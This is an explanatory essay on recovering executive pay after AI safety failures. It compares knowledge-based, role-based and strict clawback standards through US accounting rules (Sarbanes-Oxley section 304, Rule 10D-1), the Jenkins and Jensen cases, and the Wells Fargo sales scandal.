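# Recovering executive pay after AI safety failures: knowledge-based, role-based and strict standards

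## What a clawback is, and three ways to decide who must pay

A clawback lets a company or a government recover pay that an executive has already received. Most clawbacks are terms in employment contracts or company policies, and they usually apply to variable pay, such as bonuses and share awards, rather than salary. US companies adopted them after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, and European companies followed (Stark 2020, *Clawback Provisions in Executive Compensation Contracts*). In the S&P 1500, an index of US listed firms, the share of companies with a clawback policy rose from less than 1% in 2004 to 62% in 2013 (Walker 2021, *Executive Pay Clawbacks and Their Taxation*). The most common grounds for recovery in those policies were corrected earnings and misconduct.

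Suppose instead that an AI developer releases a system in 2026 and pays its chief executive several million dollars for that year. In 2029 the system causes serious harm because of a flaw it had from the start. Nobody told the chief executive about the flaw. Should she keep the money?

The harm in this example is a safety failure, which here also includes near misses and breaches of safety requirements set by the developer or by law. Existing clawback rules already apply to one leading developer, Anthropic. It went public on November 19, 2026, the first company devoted solely to AI to do so (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). US clawback rules for listed companies, however, deal with accounting errors.

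### Pay already received and pay still owed

The Bank of England's October 2025 statement on bankers' pay distinguishes "clawback" from "malus", terms that many people use interchangeably. Malus, also called forfeiture, reduces or cancels pay that a company has awarded but the employee has not yet received or gained full rights to. A clawback requires the employee to return pay that is already hers. Malus depends on deferral, the practice of paying part of an award years later.

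Suppose the chief executive's pay for 2026 was $6 million, made up of a $1 million salary, a $2 million cash bonus, and a $3 million deferred award paid in four equal yearly instalments. The harm occurs in mid-2029.

| Part of the 2026 package | Amount | When she receives it | What can reach it in mid-2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $1 million | during 2026 | neither, because it is fixed pay |
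| Cash bonus | $2 million | early 2027 | clawback |
| Deferred award, first two instalments | $1.5 million | early 2028 and early 2029 | clawback |
| Deferred award, last two instalments | $1.5 million | early 2030 and early 2031 | malus |

Malus is much easier to use than clawback because the company simply does not pay. To claw back the other $3.5 million, the company has to recover money from someone who may have spent it, paid tax on it or moved to a competitor. Bhagat and Elson (2021) warn in *Why Executive Compensation Clawbacks Don't Work* that recovery can be close to impossible once executives have cashed in their awards and left. If the company had paid the whole $5 million of variable pay in early 2027, there would have been nothing left to withhold through malus.

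British banking rules require banks to defer part of the variable pay of staff whose decisions carry the most risk. For those above a pay threshold, a bank must hold back at least 40% of the first £660,000 of variable pay and 60% of anything beyond it, for at least four years. On an award of £5 million, that comes to at least £2.87 million. The Bank of England also expects banks to freeze an employee's unpaid awards while investigating that employee, so that the money isn't paid before the case is decided.

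### Five choices that make up a clawback

Anyone who writes a clawback has to settle what triggers it, which people and pay it covers, how far back it goes, and who makes the decision.

The trigger is the event that allows or requires recovery. Stark distinguishes performance clawbacks, which apply when the facts behind a payment turn out to be false, from compliance clawbacks, which apply when an executive has behaved badly. The opening case fits neither well, because the revenue figures behind the bonus may have been accurate and the chief executive may have broken no rule. Some policies have broader triggers. The examples in British guidance for listed companies, quoted in DLA Piper's *UK reward agenda* (2025), include serious reputational damage and corporate failure. A 2018 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance suggested that boards consider recalls, product malfunctions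 and data breaches, which comes closer to a safety trigger. Banks in Britain can also cut pay after a material failure of risk management that cost the bank nothing, and a similar clause at an AI developer would cover near misses.

Older company policies were narrow in whom they covered. Of the S&P 1500 policies that Walker describes, 69% allowed recovery only from executives directly responsible for the event. In the example, such a policy would probably spare the chief executive and apply to whoever approved the faulty release.

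A clawback clause sets which kinds of pay the company can recover and how much of it. A clause that mentions only performance bonuses leaves out time-vested equity, the shares or options that an executive earns just by staying employed. Most of the policies in Walker's data let the company take back a whole award, while a large minority limited recovery to what the executive had gained from the error or misconduct.

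Time limits matter a lot when a flaw stays hidden. The look-back period is how far back a company can recover pay. In the example, a two-year period counting back from mid-2029 would exclude the $2 million cash bonus, so the company could claw back only the $1.5 million in instalments. For the senior bankers subject to compulsory deferral, Britain sets a minimum of seven years, which can be extended to ten.

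The board or its compensation committee, the directors who set executives' pay, usually has discretion over whether to claw back pay. Boards have seldom used that discretion to recover pay from their colleagues. Walker cites a count of 272 occasions on which a company with a clawback policy corrected its earnings; in only five did the board disclose an attempt to recover pay, though some executives may have repaid voluntarily. Stark concludes that boards should have little leeway and that clawbacks should work almost mechanically, from measurable criteria. This is sensible for accounts, which auditors can recalculate. But there is no equally settled measure of how unsafe an AI system was when it was released, so a safety clawback is likely to need someone's judgement, which would again let reluctant directors choose not to recover pay.

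### Degrees of knowing

"She didn't know" can describe several quite different situations. Lawyers sort them by state of mind, and two American sources give the usual definitions: the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A* (2011), a patent case about deep fryers. From most to least aware, with an AI example for each:

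- Actual knowledge: the person is aware of the fact. The chief executive read the test report that described the flaw.
- Wilful blindness: the person believes that a fact is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. She suspected what the tests would find and told staff not to send her the results.
- Recklessness: the person knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it. She knew that the safety team had run out of time to test the system, and released it anyway.
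- Constructive knowledge: the person had reason to know, so the law treats her as knowing. The report sat unopened in her inbox.
- Negligence: the person should have been aware of the risk and was not. She never arranged for serious test results to reach her at all.

Constructive knowledge and negligence overlap, but constructive knowledge concerns a particular fact that the executive could have learned, while negligence concerns the care she took. For a crime of negligence, the *Model Penal Code* requires a gross departure from what a reasonable person would have done.

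The fryer case shows how a court can find wilful blindness without a confession. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, copied a competitor's fryer, choosing a model sold overseas, where products usually carry no US patent markings. It then asked a lawyer whether its product infringed any patents, without mentioning that the design was a copy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury could infer from this that the company had deliberately blinded itself, but that merely ignoring a known risk would not have been enough.

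Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented. He doubted that wilful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge, and thought the answer might depend on why a person stayed ignorant. The same doubt applies to AI companies. Two chief executives could both truthfully say that nobody told them the test results, even if one avoided the results to protect a launch date and the other stayed out of the testing so that the safety team could reach its verdict without pressure from above.

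### Three standards

Under a knowledge-based standard, an executive must return pay only if someone shows that she knew of the danger or deliberately avoided knowing. The chief executive in the example keeps her pay unless investigators find that she arranged not to be told.

The effect of a knowledge test then depends largely on what counts as "the danger". The heads of AI companies have often said in public that their systems could be catastrophic. Four nonprofit groups used such statements when they sued five developers in November 2026, alleging that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. If general awareness of risk were enough, almost any AI chief executive would have to repay after a failure. If the test required knowledge of the particular flaw, few would,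 because flaws usually come to light several levels below them. Anyone drafting a knowledge-based clawback would have to decide where between these two to set the requirement, and that decision might matter more than the choice of standard.

A role-based standard makes an executive responsible for failures in the area assigned to her. She usually has a reasonable-steps defence, which lets her keep her pay if she did what a competent person in her post would have done. The chief executive in the example loses pay if safe release was part of her job and she cannot show that there was adequate testing and a working channel for reporting problems.

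The Bank of England combines this approach with elements of the knowledge-based one. It expects banks to consider cutting the pay of people who knew of a failure, or could reasonably have been expected to know, and did not take adequate steps. The same expectation covers senior staff who were indirectly responsible because of their role, such as those who set the bank's culture and strategy. When setting the amount, a bank may consider how culpable each person was and how close they were to the incident. So a banker who did not know of a failure might still lose pay, but less than if they had known.

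Strict liability, or liability without fault, does not depend on state of mind. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of a pet tiger, whose owner is in many places responsible for anyone it hurts, however careful the owner was. Under a strict clawback, the chief executive in the example loses her pay once it is clear that the trigger occurred. Her lawyers could still argue that the harm came from a user's misuse rather than the flaw, or that it fell short of "serious".

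### Three purposes

People who disagree about the opening case may be disagreeing about what a clawback is for. It can return money that an executive never earned, discourage carelessness, or punish someone who deserves blame. How much it matters that the executive didn't know about the problem depends on which of these purposes the clawback serves.

What an executive knew matters least when the aim is to return unearned pay. In Walker's example, an executive receives a $1 million bonus for hitting an earnings target, but the company later corrects its earnings downwards, and on the correct figures the bonus would have been $700,000. She owes $300,000 whether or not she knew about the error, because she was never entitled to that money. The US securities regulator, the SEC, follows this reasoning in its 2022 rule on accounting errors, *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded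 Compensation*, which applies "regardless of any fault".

Even here, an innocent executive can end up worse off than if the company had never paid her. Walker points out that tax can take about half of a large bonus. An executive who repays $1 million after a year and gets no tax back loses about $500,000, so Walker argues for a full refund of the tax.

It is harder to say what a chief executive "never earned" after a safety failure. If her bonus depended on the system passing certain safety tests, and the results were wrong, the board can recalculate the bonus as it would with faulty accounts. If the bonus was based on revenue, the board has no wrong figure to correct, because the company did earn that revenue. The board would have to guess what it would have paid her had it known about the flaw, and it might well have paid the same bonus for a later release.

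An executive's ignorance matters somewhat more when the aim is to deter carelessness, though this depends on the kind of ignorance. A threat to her pay cannot make a chief executive fix a flaw she has never heard of, but it can give her a reason to fund more testing and make sure that bad news reaches her. In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) recalls that personal legal exposure made him want to hear about problems early while running a supplement company. This is one founder's recollection, and it concerns legal liability in general, which can be a much heavier penalty than losing a bonus. But it shows how a penalty could influence someone who did not know of the specific danger. The SEC treats better incentives as a further benefit of its accounting rule, whose main purpose is to return the money.

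"I didn't know" is strongest as a defense against punishment. Criminal law normally requires a guilty state of mind. When a statute does not specify one, the *Model Penal Code* requires the prosecution to show at least recklessness, and it allows liability without any fault only for minor violations and under statutes that plainly provide for it. By that standard, a chief executive who had built a sound reporting system but was deceived by a subordinate deserves no punishment. One who never asked about testing may deserve some, since negligence is also a kind of fault.

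The purpose of a clawback also affects the amount. To return unearned pay, a company needs to recover only the excess, which is $300,000 in Walker's illustration. A company that wants to deter or punish has reason to take the whole bonus, but it then needs a stronger justification if the executive says she did nothing wrong.

### The company's liability and the executive's pay

Clawbacks are separate from what the company owes to the people it harmed. Most of the current argument about strict liability for AI, including the debate that Kahn describes, is about companies. The November lawsuit is also against companies. Nonprofit groups are suing five developers to block their development of AI models, and a victory would not in itself cost any executive a bonus. Tsetis, who has invested in Anthropic and xAI, objects that the company generally pays while the people who made the decisions rarely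 do.

A clawback affects those people but does little for victims. The money ordinarily goes back to the company, and so to its shareholders. It is also small compared with the harm. In the example, malus and clawback together could apply to at most $5 million, while the damages from a serious accident could be many times larger. A legislature could therefore hold AI companies strictly liable to their victims and still let executives keep their pay unless they knew of the danger. It could also let a company cut an executive's pay after a near miss, when there are no victims to compensate.

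## US accounting rules that take back pay without asking who was at fault

Two US federal rules can cost executives of listed companies their bonuses even if they knew nothing about the accounting problem. Congress passed Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It applies when misconduct has led a company to publish false accounts. Rule 10D-1, which the SEC adopted in 2022, also covers honest accounting mistakes.

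### Section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Section 304 works in three steps:

1. A company has to restate its accounts, meaning that it must correct figures it has already published, because they materially broke a financial reporting requirement.
2. The breach resulted from misconduct, a word that the section does not define.
3. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must then repay the company any bonus, incentive pay or equity-based pay they received in the 12 months after the faulty accounts first came out. They must also hand over any profit from selling the company's securities in those months.

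Suppose a company publishes false annual results on March 1, 2027. Its chief executive receives a $2 million bonus in April and makes a $500,000 profit selling shares in November. She owes $2.5 million, even if accurate accounts would have earned her most of the same bonus. If she sells more shares in April 2028, she keeps that profit, because the rule covers only the 12 months after the false results were published.

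Only the SEC can enforce the section. In 2008 a federal appeals court held, in a case about the digital-watermarking company Digimarc, that shareholders cannot sue under it. The section has no reasonable-steps defence, so the only relief it offers an innocent executive is an exemption from the SEC, which can exempt anyone it chooses.

### A chief executive whose staff deceived him

For seven years the SEC used section 304 only against executives it also accused of wrongdoing. In July 2009 it sued Maynard Jenkins without accusing him of any. Jenkins had run the car-parts retailer CSK Auto from 1997 to 2007. CSK had overstated its profits for 2002, 2003 and 2004 by mishandling money that it claimed its suppliers owed it. It corrected the accounts in 2004 and again in 2007. The first correction left in some debts that the company knew it could not collect, and described the errors as mistakes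 rather than fraud.

Jenkins had certified the false accounts, but the SEC did not allege that he knew or should have known about the fraud, so its case did not rest even on negligence. According to Jones Day's *SEC Faces Challenge to Its Attempt to "Claw back" Millions* (2009), both the SEC and the Department of Justice alleged that the officers who ran the scheme had actively hidden it from him. The SEC still sought more than $2 million in bonuses and other incentive pay, and more than $2 million in profits from share sales.

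Jenkins asked the court to dismiss the case. His lawyers wrote that, in the SEC's view, he had to pay because he was "captain of the ship", even though his crew had been mutinous. In *SEC v. Jenkins* (2010), Judge G. Murray Snow refused to dismiss the case and addressed several objections.

Jenkins argued that "misconduct" had to mean misconduct by the executive who was being asked to pay, and that a court should resolve any ambiguity in a punitive law in the defendant's favour. Snow found no ambiguity. The section refers to a company breaking the rules as a result of misconduct, and a company can act only through its people, so misconduct by any officer or employee doing company work is enough. The law's history supported this reading, because early House of Representatives versions had required misconduct by the executive and Congress removed that requirement before passing the act.

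Jenkins also relied on the ordinary legal principle that a company officer is not liable for what subordinates do merely because he supervises them. He argued that Congress had to be clear if it wanted to depart from that principle. Snow concluded from the text that Congress had done so clearly.

He complained mainly that the government was punishing an innocent man. Snow answered that a chief executive who receives a bonus or sells shares while the accounts are false may benefit from investors' mistaken view of the company, whether or not he knows they are mistaken. It was therefore reasonable for Congress to make him repay the money. On this view, section 304 requires the repayment of a gain rather than punishing anyone.

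The answer is only partly convincing, because an executive who may have benefited did not necessarily benefit. Jenkins's lawyers pointed out that the SEC had not said how CSK calculated his bonus, let alone shown that the fraud had increased it. If the fraud added $100,000 to a $1 million bonus, taking back the other $900,000 looks a lot like punishment. Snow held that it was too early to say whether the SEC was seeking an unconstitutional penalty, and that a "severe and unjustified deprivation" might raise constitutional issues once the facts were known.

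By then the two sides were closer than they had been in their filings, and mostly disagreed about the amount. Jones Day's *Court Upholds SEC's Ability to "Claw Back" Millions from Senior Executive* (2010) says that the SEC appeared to retreat during argument and to seek only what Jenkins had received because of the fraud. His lawyer conceded that the government could constitutionally use the section against an innocent executive to prevent unjust enrichment.

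Jones Day, a law firm that advises companies, added the practical objection that chief executives cannot possibly monitor every action of every employee. This is a reason to doubt section 304 as a deterrent, but a much weaker reason to oppose using it to return money. Section 304 is also narrower than the objection implies, because it applies only to lapses that make the published accounts materially false, and the chief executive has to certify those accounts personally.

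Jenkins settled in November 2011 for $2,796,467, according to the SEC's *Former CEO to Return $2.8 Million in Bonuses and Stock Profits* (2011). The money went to O'Reilly Automotive, which had since bought CSK, so it benefited O'Reilly's shareholders, only some of whom can have owned CSK during the fraud. In *Another SEC Clawback Settlement*, the lawyers Carlin, Savarese and colleagues (2011) thought the outcome sent mixed signals: making a blameless chief executive pay would encourage the SEC to try again, but it had accepted well under the $4 million it first wanted. Walden O'Dell, the former head of the cash-machine maker Diebold, also settled and repaid his bonuses and shares, though the SEC did not accuse him of misconduct.

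### SEC v. Jensen

A trial judge's reading of a statute does not bind other courts, so the question remained unsettled until an appeals court considered it in 2016. After Basin Water, a water-treatment company, restated its earnings, the SEC sought repayment from its former chief executive, Peter Jensen, and former chief financial officer, Thomas Tekulve. The trial judge found that no misconduct by either man had caused the misstatement and concluded that they owed nothing under section 304.

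The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set that judgment aside by three votes to none and sent the case back. The judges held that the act's text and history allow the SEC to recover pay from chief executives and chief financial officers who were not themselves at fault. They quoted Snow's reasoning that an executive can benefit unfairly from misconduct without knowing about it. Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Clarifies Whose Misconduct Triggers SOX 304* calls this the first appeals court decision on the question.

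Several of the leading AI developers have their headquarters in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit. The decision does not set a limit on how much the SEC can take from an innocent executive, and Jenkins settled before any court answered that question in his case.

### Rule 10D-1: only the excess, but from more people

The Dodd-Frank Act, a set of financial reforms that became law six weeks after Snow's ruling, largely avoids the problem of how much pay to recover. Section 954 required the SEC to make listed companies recover only the part of an executive's pay that exceeded what accurate accounts would have justified. But it also dropped the requirement that someone had done something wrong.

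The SEC took twelve years to write the rule. It published a first version in July 2015 and asked for more comments in 2021 and 2022 (Nixon Peabody, *FAQs SEC's New Incentive Compensation Clawback and Disclosure Rules*, 2022). Commissioners adopted the final version by three votes to two in October 2022, and the dissenters called it too broad and too prescriptive. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq then gave listed companies until December 1, 2023 to adopt a matching policy.

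| | Section 304 | Rule 10D-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A restatement that results from misconduct | A restatement to correct a material error, honest or not |
| Who repays | Chief executive and chief financial officer | All current and former executive officers who received excess pay |
| Period | 12 months after the faulty accounts first came out | Three completed fiscal years before the company had to restate |
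| Amount | All bonuses, incentive pay and equity pay, plus profits from share sales | The excess in pay that depended on a financial measure |
| Who recovers it | The SEC, by suing | The company, which can lose its stock exchange listing if it does not |

The trigger includes "little r" restatements, which correct errors that were too small to make the old accounts misleading but would distort the current year's accounts if left alone or fixed all at once. SEC staff thought such corrections might be about three times as common as the larger kind, according to Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Final Rules On Compensation Clawbacks* (2022).

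Directors can decline to recover the money only if outside lawyers and other third parties would cost more than the amount to be recovered, if recovery would break a home-country law that predates the rule, or if it would cause an employee retirement plan to lose its tax status. Before relying on the cost exception, the company must make a reasonable attempt to collect. These limits are a big change from the voluntary policies described earlier, under which boards seldom tried to recover pay.

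The SEC's *Exchange Act Rule* also prohibits a company from indemnifying an executive, that is, covering her loss. Without this ban, a board could recover the money and then give it back to her. The company also may not pay for insurance against the loss, although an executive may buy a policy herself.

### A worked example

Take the AI chief executive from the opening case, who received a $2 million cash bonus for 2026. Suppose the bonus depended on revenue. She would get $1 million if revenue reached $8 billion, and a further $500,000 for each additional $1 billion. The company reported $10 billion:

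$1 million + (2 × $500,000) = $2 million

In March 2029 the company discovers that it counted $1.2 billion of customers' payments in 2026 that belonged in 2027. Revenue for 2026 was really $8.8 billion, so the bonus should have been:

$1 million + (0.8 × $500,000) = $1.4 million

The executive owes the $600,000 difference even though a junior accountant made the mistake, nobody intended it, and the money arrived a few months later. If she paid $300,000 of tax on the excess, she still owes the full $600,000, because the company must calculate the amount before tax.

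If the company has to prepare a restatement in March 2029, the rule covers pay for 2026, 2027 and 2028. It treats a bonus as received in the year the executive met the target, even if the company paid it later, so the 2026 bonus falls in the first year covered. If the error had come to light in March 2030, she would have kept the whole $2 million.

Her other $3 million for 2026 was a deferred award. If it consisted of time-vested shares, she would keep all of them, because the rule covers only pay that depends at least partly on a financial measure. The SEC drew the line there because correcting a revenue figure doesn't change how long an executive worked. If the company had required revenue of $9 billion before any of the shares vested, she would have to return every share that had vested on the false figure.

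If someone had moved the revenue on purpose, Section 304 would let the SEC seek much more from her: the entire $2 million bonus, any shares she received in the 12 months after the false results came out, including time-vested ones, and her profits from selling shares in that period. Among the company's other executives, the SEC could seek pay only from the chief financial officer.

### Do accounting clawbacks improve the accounts?

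Most of the research predates Rule 10D-1 and covers companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily. In *Does Voluntary Adoption of a Clawback Provision Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (2013), deHaan, Hodge and Shevlin matched adopters with similar companies that had no clawback and compared how the two groups changed. Reporting improved at the adopters, both in measures of the accounts, such as how often a company just met or beat earnings forecasts, and in how investors responded to announced earnings.

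Chan and co-authors found in a 2015 paper in *The Accounting Review* that the total amount of earnings management did not fall after companies adopted clawbacks. The companies made less use of accounting judgements to improve their profits, but more use of real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach an earnings target. A restatement can correct a false estimate, but a company that accurately reports lower research spending has nothing to restate. The adopters' profitability and share prices improved at first, but the improvement reversed after about three years.

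These results are compatible, since accounts can become more accurate while the business decisions behind them get worse. Chan and co-authors' finding seems more relevant to AI. If a safety clawback applied only when a developer misreported its test results, executives might respond by running fewer tests. A drafter could guard against this by also applying the clawback when a developer failed to run adequate tests.

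In both studies, boards that adopted clawbacks voluntarily may have been improving their controls in other ways at the same time, and matching companies on size or profitability cannot fully correct for that. The compulsory rule avoids this problem, but it covered nearly all listed companies at once, leaving few similar ones for comparison.

### What the SEC proposed in 2026

Companies have been pushing the SEC to ease its pay rules. At a June 2025 roundtable, several speakers described significant difficulties with the mandatory clawback, according to Goodwin's *SEC Submits Executive Compensation Disclosure Rulemaking for OIRA Review* (2026). Investors were more supportive of the existing disclosure rules, though many found the pay tables hard to follow.

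On November 13, 2026, the SEC proposed a broad rewrite of what companies must tell investors about pay. The duty to recover pay would not change. Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) explains that companies would no longer tick boxes on the cover of their annual reports to show that they had corrected an error and checked whether executives owed money back. The proposal would also remove some related disclosures. The SEC considers these requirements burdensome and of little use to investors. But the boxes are the easiest way for an outsider to find companies that should have recovered pay, so removing them would make it harder to check whether boards comply.

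Another part of the proposal could matter more for safety clawbacks. Companies now publish detailed pay figures for five or more executives. Under the proposal, they would in most cases publish them only for the chief executive and the chief financial officer. The pay of a head of research or a head of safety, whom a role-based standard might hold responsible, would usually no longer be public. Rule 10D-1 would still apply to those who are executive officers.

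The changes are not final, and comments are due by January 19, 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026), if the SEC adopts them in 2027, companies with calendar fiscal years would first have to follow them in their 2029 proxy statements, the documents they send shareholders before annual meetings.

### Why a safety failure would trigger neither rule

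If the revenue figures were right but the company's AI system causes serious harm in 2029 because of a flaw it had in 2026, the company has nothing to restate. Damages, legal fees and lost customers will reduce its profits for 2029 and later years, because accountants record new costs in the year they arise. A company corrects old accounts only if they were wrong on the facts available when it prepared them.

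If managers falsified safety tests, that would be misconduct in the ordinary sense, but it would not by itself trigger section 304, which applies only to misconduct that makes the accounts materially false. An executive could therefore keep a bonus after a subordinate lied about whether a system was dangerous, even though the executive could lose it over a subordinate's lie about suppliers' debts.

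A safety failure could still lead to a restatement indirectly. For example, the company might have known by the end of 2028 that it would probably have to pay large damages, but wrongly left the expected cost out of that year's accounts. Rule 10D-1 would then apply, but only to the amount that the omission had added to executives' bonuses. If the bonuses depended on revenue, the executives would owe nothing, because damages reduce profit but not revenue.

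Rule 10D-1 also covers only pay that depends on financial measures, which include figures from the accounts, share price and total shareholder return. A bonus for completing a project or passing a safety test is outside the rule, even if the test results later turn out to be false. If an AI company's board paid bonuses for safety, as many people would like, the compulsory clawback would not cover them, and the board would need to write its own recovery terms.

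Snow's argument about innocent benefit could extend to safety, though neither rule takes it that far. An executive who sells shares while investors wrongly believe that a system is safe may get a higher price than if they had known about the flaw, whether or not she knew about it herself. Recovering that gain would require an estimate of what the shares would have been worth had investors known. Rule 10D-1 already requires something similar when a bonus depended on the share price, because companies must make a reasonable estimate of how much the accounting error raised that price. The estimate would be harder after an AI accident, because the fall in the share price would reflect the lawsuits, the prospect of new regulation and the harm itself, as well as the news that the system had been flawed since 2026.

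## Wells Fargo: recovering pay when the executives' knowledge was disputed

Wells Fargo is the leading example of a company taking large sums from its executives after a failure that was not an accounting error. Between September 2016 and April 2017, the bank's board took a total of about $135 million from John Stumpf, the chief executive, and Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, known as the Community Bank. Both had received warnings for years. The board could act without settling the dispute over how much each of them had understood.

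Tolstedt's division set sales goals that its managers expected only half the regions to reach. Under pressure to meet them, some staff opened accounts without customers' permission and moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look active. Members of the U.S. Senate (2016) cited 1.5 million bank accounts and almost 600,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised. On September 8, 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle with two federal agencies and the Los Angeles City Attorney. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees for sales misconduct since 2011.

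Little of this affected the bank's published figures. Consultants removed every suspect account and card from its "cross-sell" figure, the average number of products that a customer household held. This changed the figure, which was about six, by at most 0.04 in any quarter, according to Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Section 304 did not apply because the bank had no financial statements to restate, and Rule 10D-1 did not yet exist. The board could therefore recover pay only under the bank's own pay terms.

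### What the board took

A week after the settlement, senators asked Stumpf whether the board would claw back executives' pay. He faced a hostile Senate hearing on September 20. Five days later the independent directors cancelled all of Tolstedt's unvested share awards, and Stumpf agreed to give up all of his. Neither received a bonus for 2016. Stumpf resigned on October 12.

Tolstedt also had vested options, rights to buy shares at a fixed price, which she could have cashed in at any time. The directors issued a notice dismissing her for cause, but offered to withdraw it if she promised not to use the options during their investigation. She accepted and let the board decide after the investigation how many she would lose, according to Wells Fargo's *Form 8-K* (2016).

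Four directors ran the investigation with the law firm Shearman & Sterling, which interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. In April 2017 the board confirmed that there had been cause to dismiss Tolstedt, cancelled her options, and decided to take back shares that Stumpf had received a year earlier.

| Decision | Executive | What the board took | Value | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
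| September 2016 | Stumpf | Unvested share awards | $41.2 million | Malus |
| September 2016 | Tolstedt | Unvested share awards | $18.8 million | Malus |
| April 2017 | Tolstedt | Vested options she had not used | $47.3 million | Cancellation of vested pay |
| April 2017 | Stumpf | Shares paid out in March 2016 | About $28 million | Clawback |

Wells Fargo (2017) described all of this as "clawing back" $69 million from Stumpf and $67 million from Tolstedt. Only Stumpf's $28 million, about a fifth of the total, was pay that an executive had to return. The directors published their report three days after deciding to recover it, so the report confirms the decision but not the repayment. Tolstedt's options fall between malus and clawback, because she had earned them but never exercised them, so the board could cancel them.

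Both executives kept a great deal. In February 2017 Stumpf still owned about 2.4 million Wells Fargo shares, worth roughly $109 million at the price the bank had used to value his cancelled awards. U.S. senators had complained in October 2016 that he had forfeited only a fraction of his total pay. The board also let Tolstedt keep her past annual bonuses, which senators put at more than $20 million for 2010 to 2015. The bank had sometimes justified her bonuses by citing her division's strong cross-selling, so they were probably the pay most closely connected to the false accounts.

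### What Tolstedt and Stumpf knew

In 2004 Tolstedt warned Stumpf by email that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". Regional managers later told her that the sales goals were unreasonable and led to bad behaviour. In 2012 one of them, Lisa Stevens, took her concerns to the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin, and Tolstedt told her to stop talking to him. By late 2013 Tolstedt knew that the bank was dismissing roughly 1,000 people a year, about 1% of her division's staff, for sales misconduct.

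The directors concluded that she had resisted scrutiny and kept information from the board. They thought she had probably wanted to deal with the problem on her own terms rather than to encourage misconduct. She declined an interview on her lawyers' advice. Her lawyers rejected the findings, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Report blames retail executive for Wells Fargo sales scandal* (2017).

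Stumpf knew many of the same facts but drew a different conclusion. He had heard about misconduct at a Colorado branch in 2002, and over the years he received many complaints, which he or his assistants passed to subordinates without following up. In November 2013, after the *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales practices, he asked how many people the bank was dismissing. He was told 1%, which he took as good news because he thought it meant that 99% were behaving properly. The directors found no sign that he looked into it further in 2013 or 2014. In May 2015, after Los Angeles sued the bank, he wrote to a colleague that the problem was "not systemic".

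Stumpf's reasoning was flawed because the 1% included only the people the bank had caught, and the bank was dismissing a similar share every year. But this was poor judgement rather than wilful blindness, since he had asked for the number and received it. A knowledge-based clawback would have depended on whether knowing about 1,000 dismissals a year amounted to knowing that the sales system was causing the misconduct. The same difficulty would arise if the chief executive of an AI company had seen a list of failed safety tests and thought the failures were isolated.

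### How the dismissal figures disappeared

Tolstedt's risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, had been softening reports for years. In 2012 she told the head of corporate security that his reporting made the problem sound "so much worse than it is". Another time, she preferred to give information orally because regulators would read the slides.

The most serious omission came in May 2015. The board's risk committee wanted a full account of the problem, and Stumpf told the staff preparing it to include the number and percentage of employees dismissed. A draft gave the 1% figure, but it was gone after a conference call between Tolstedt's division and the bank's lawyers. Everyone on the call whom the investigators interviewed said they could not remember why. The directors thought, based on the emails, that Russ Anderson had most likely argued, with Tolstedt's support, that the number was unreliable.

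The head of internal investigations had already defended the data, which showed 1,229 departures over sales misconduct in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. The committee instead heard that the bank had dismissed 230 people after one investigation. Several directors left the meeting believing that the total was 200 to 300 people, mostly in Southern California. They did not receive accurate annual figures until May 2016, and learned of the 5,300 dismissals only from the September settlement.

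### The pay terms behind the recoveries

Wells Fargo's *Definitive Notice and Proxy Statement* for 2017 describes the bank's two formal clawback policies. One applied only if misconduct had contributed to a restatement. The other covered pay based on materially inaccurate financial information or performance measures, whether or not the executive was responsible. Neither clearly fit a sales scandal that barely changed the bank's figures.

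The board relied mainly on the forfeiture terms in its share awards, which were much broader and included elements of all three standards. The board's pay committee could cancel unpaid awards for misconduct that might harm the bank's reputation. It could also cancel them if an executive, including as a supervisor, had been grossly negligent in failing to identify, report or manage a serious risk, which is close to a role-based standard. Another trigger was a material failure of risk management at the bank or in the executive's division, with no mention of personal fault. Once the committee decided a trigger had occurred, it had full discretion to cancel all or part of an award.

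In February 2017 the board used this discretion to cancel the 2016 bonuses of eight senior executives whom it did not accuse of wrongdoing. It also cut their payouts from a 2014 share award by up to half. Together, these measures cost them about $32 million. The bank described this as collective accountability and said it had not found its top continuing executives individually culpable.

Loughlin, one of the eight, had pressed Tolstedt's division for answers but had also advised against cutting pay for 2014. The board treated some Community Bank leaders more leniently because they had made reasonable efforts to challenge the sales goals. This leniency resembles a reasonable-steps defence, although the pay terms did not set one out.

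The forfeiture terms covered only unpaid share awards, so the board needed a different power to take back Tolstedt's options. It relied on its finding that it had cause to dismiss her and on the authority she had given it in September.

The legal basis for Stumpf's clawback is harder to identify. The bank had already paid him the shares, and Wells Fargo's report does not cite the clause that allowed the board to take them back. The second clawback policy covered paid awards only if they were based on inaccurate figures. This award depended on the bank's return on equity, which the fake customer accounts can hardly have changed, so Stumpf might have had a good argument for keeping the shares. An AI developer that wants to recover pay after a safety failure should therefore have a clawback policy that explicitly covers pay executives have already received.

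### What the regulator and prosecutors needed to prove

In January 2020 Stumpf accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks. Tolstedt accepted a ban and a $17 million penalty in March 2023.

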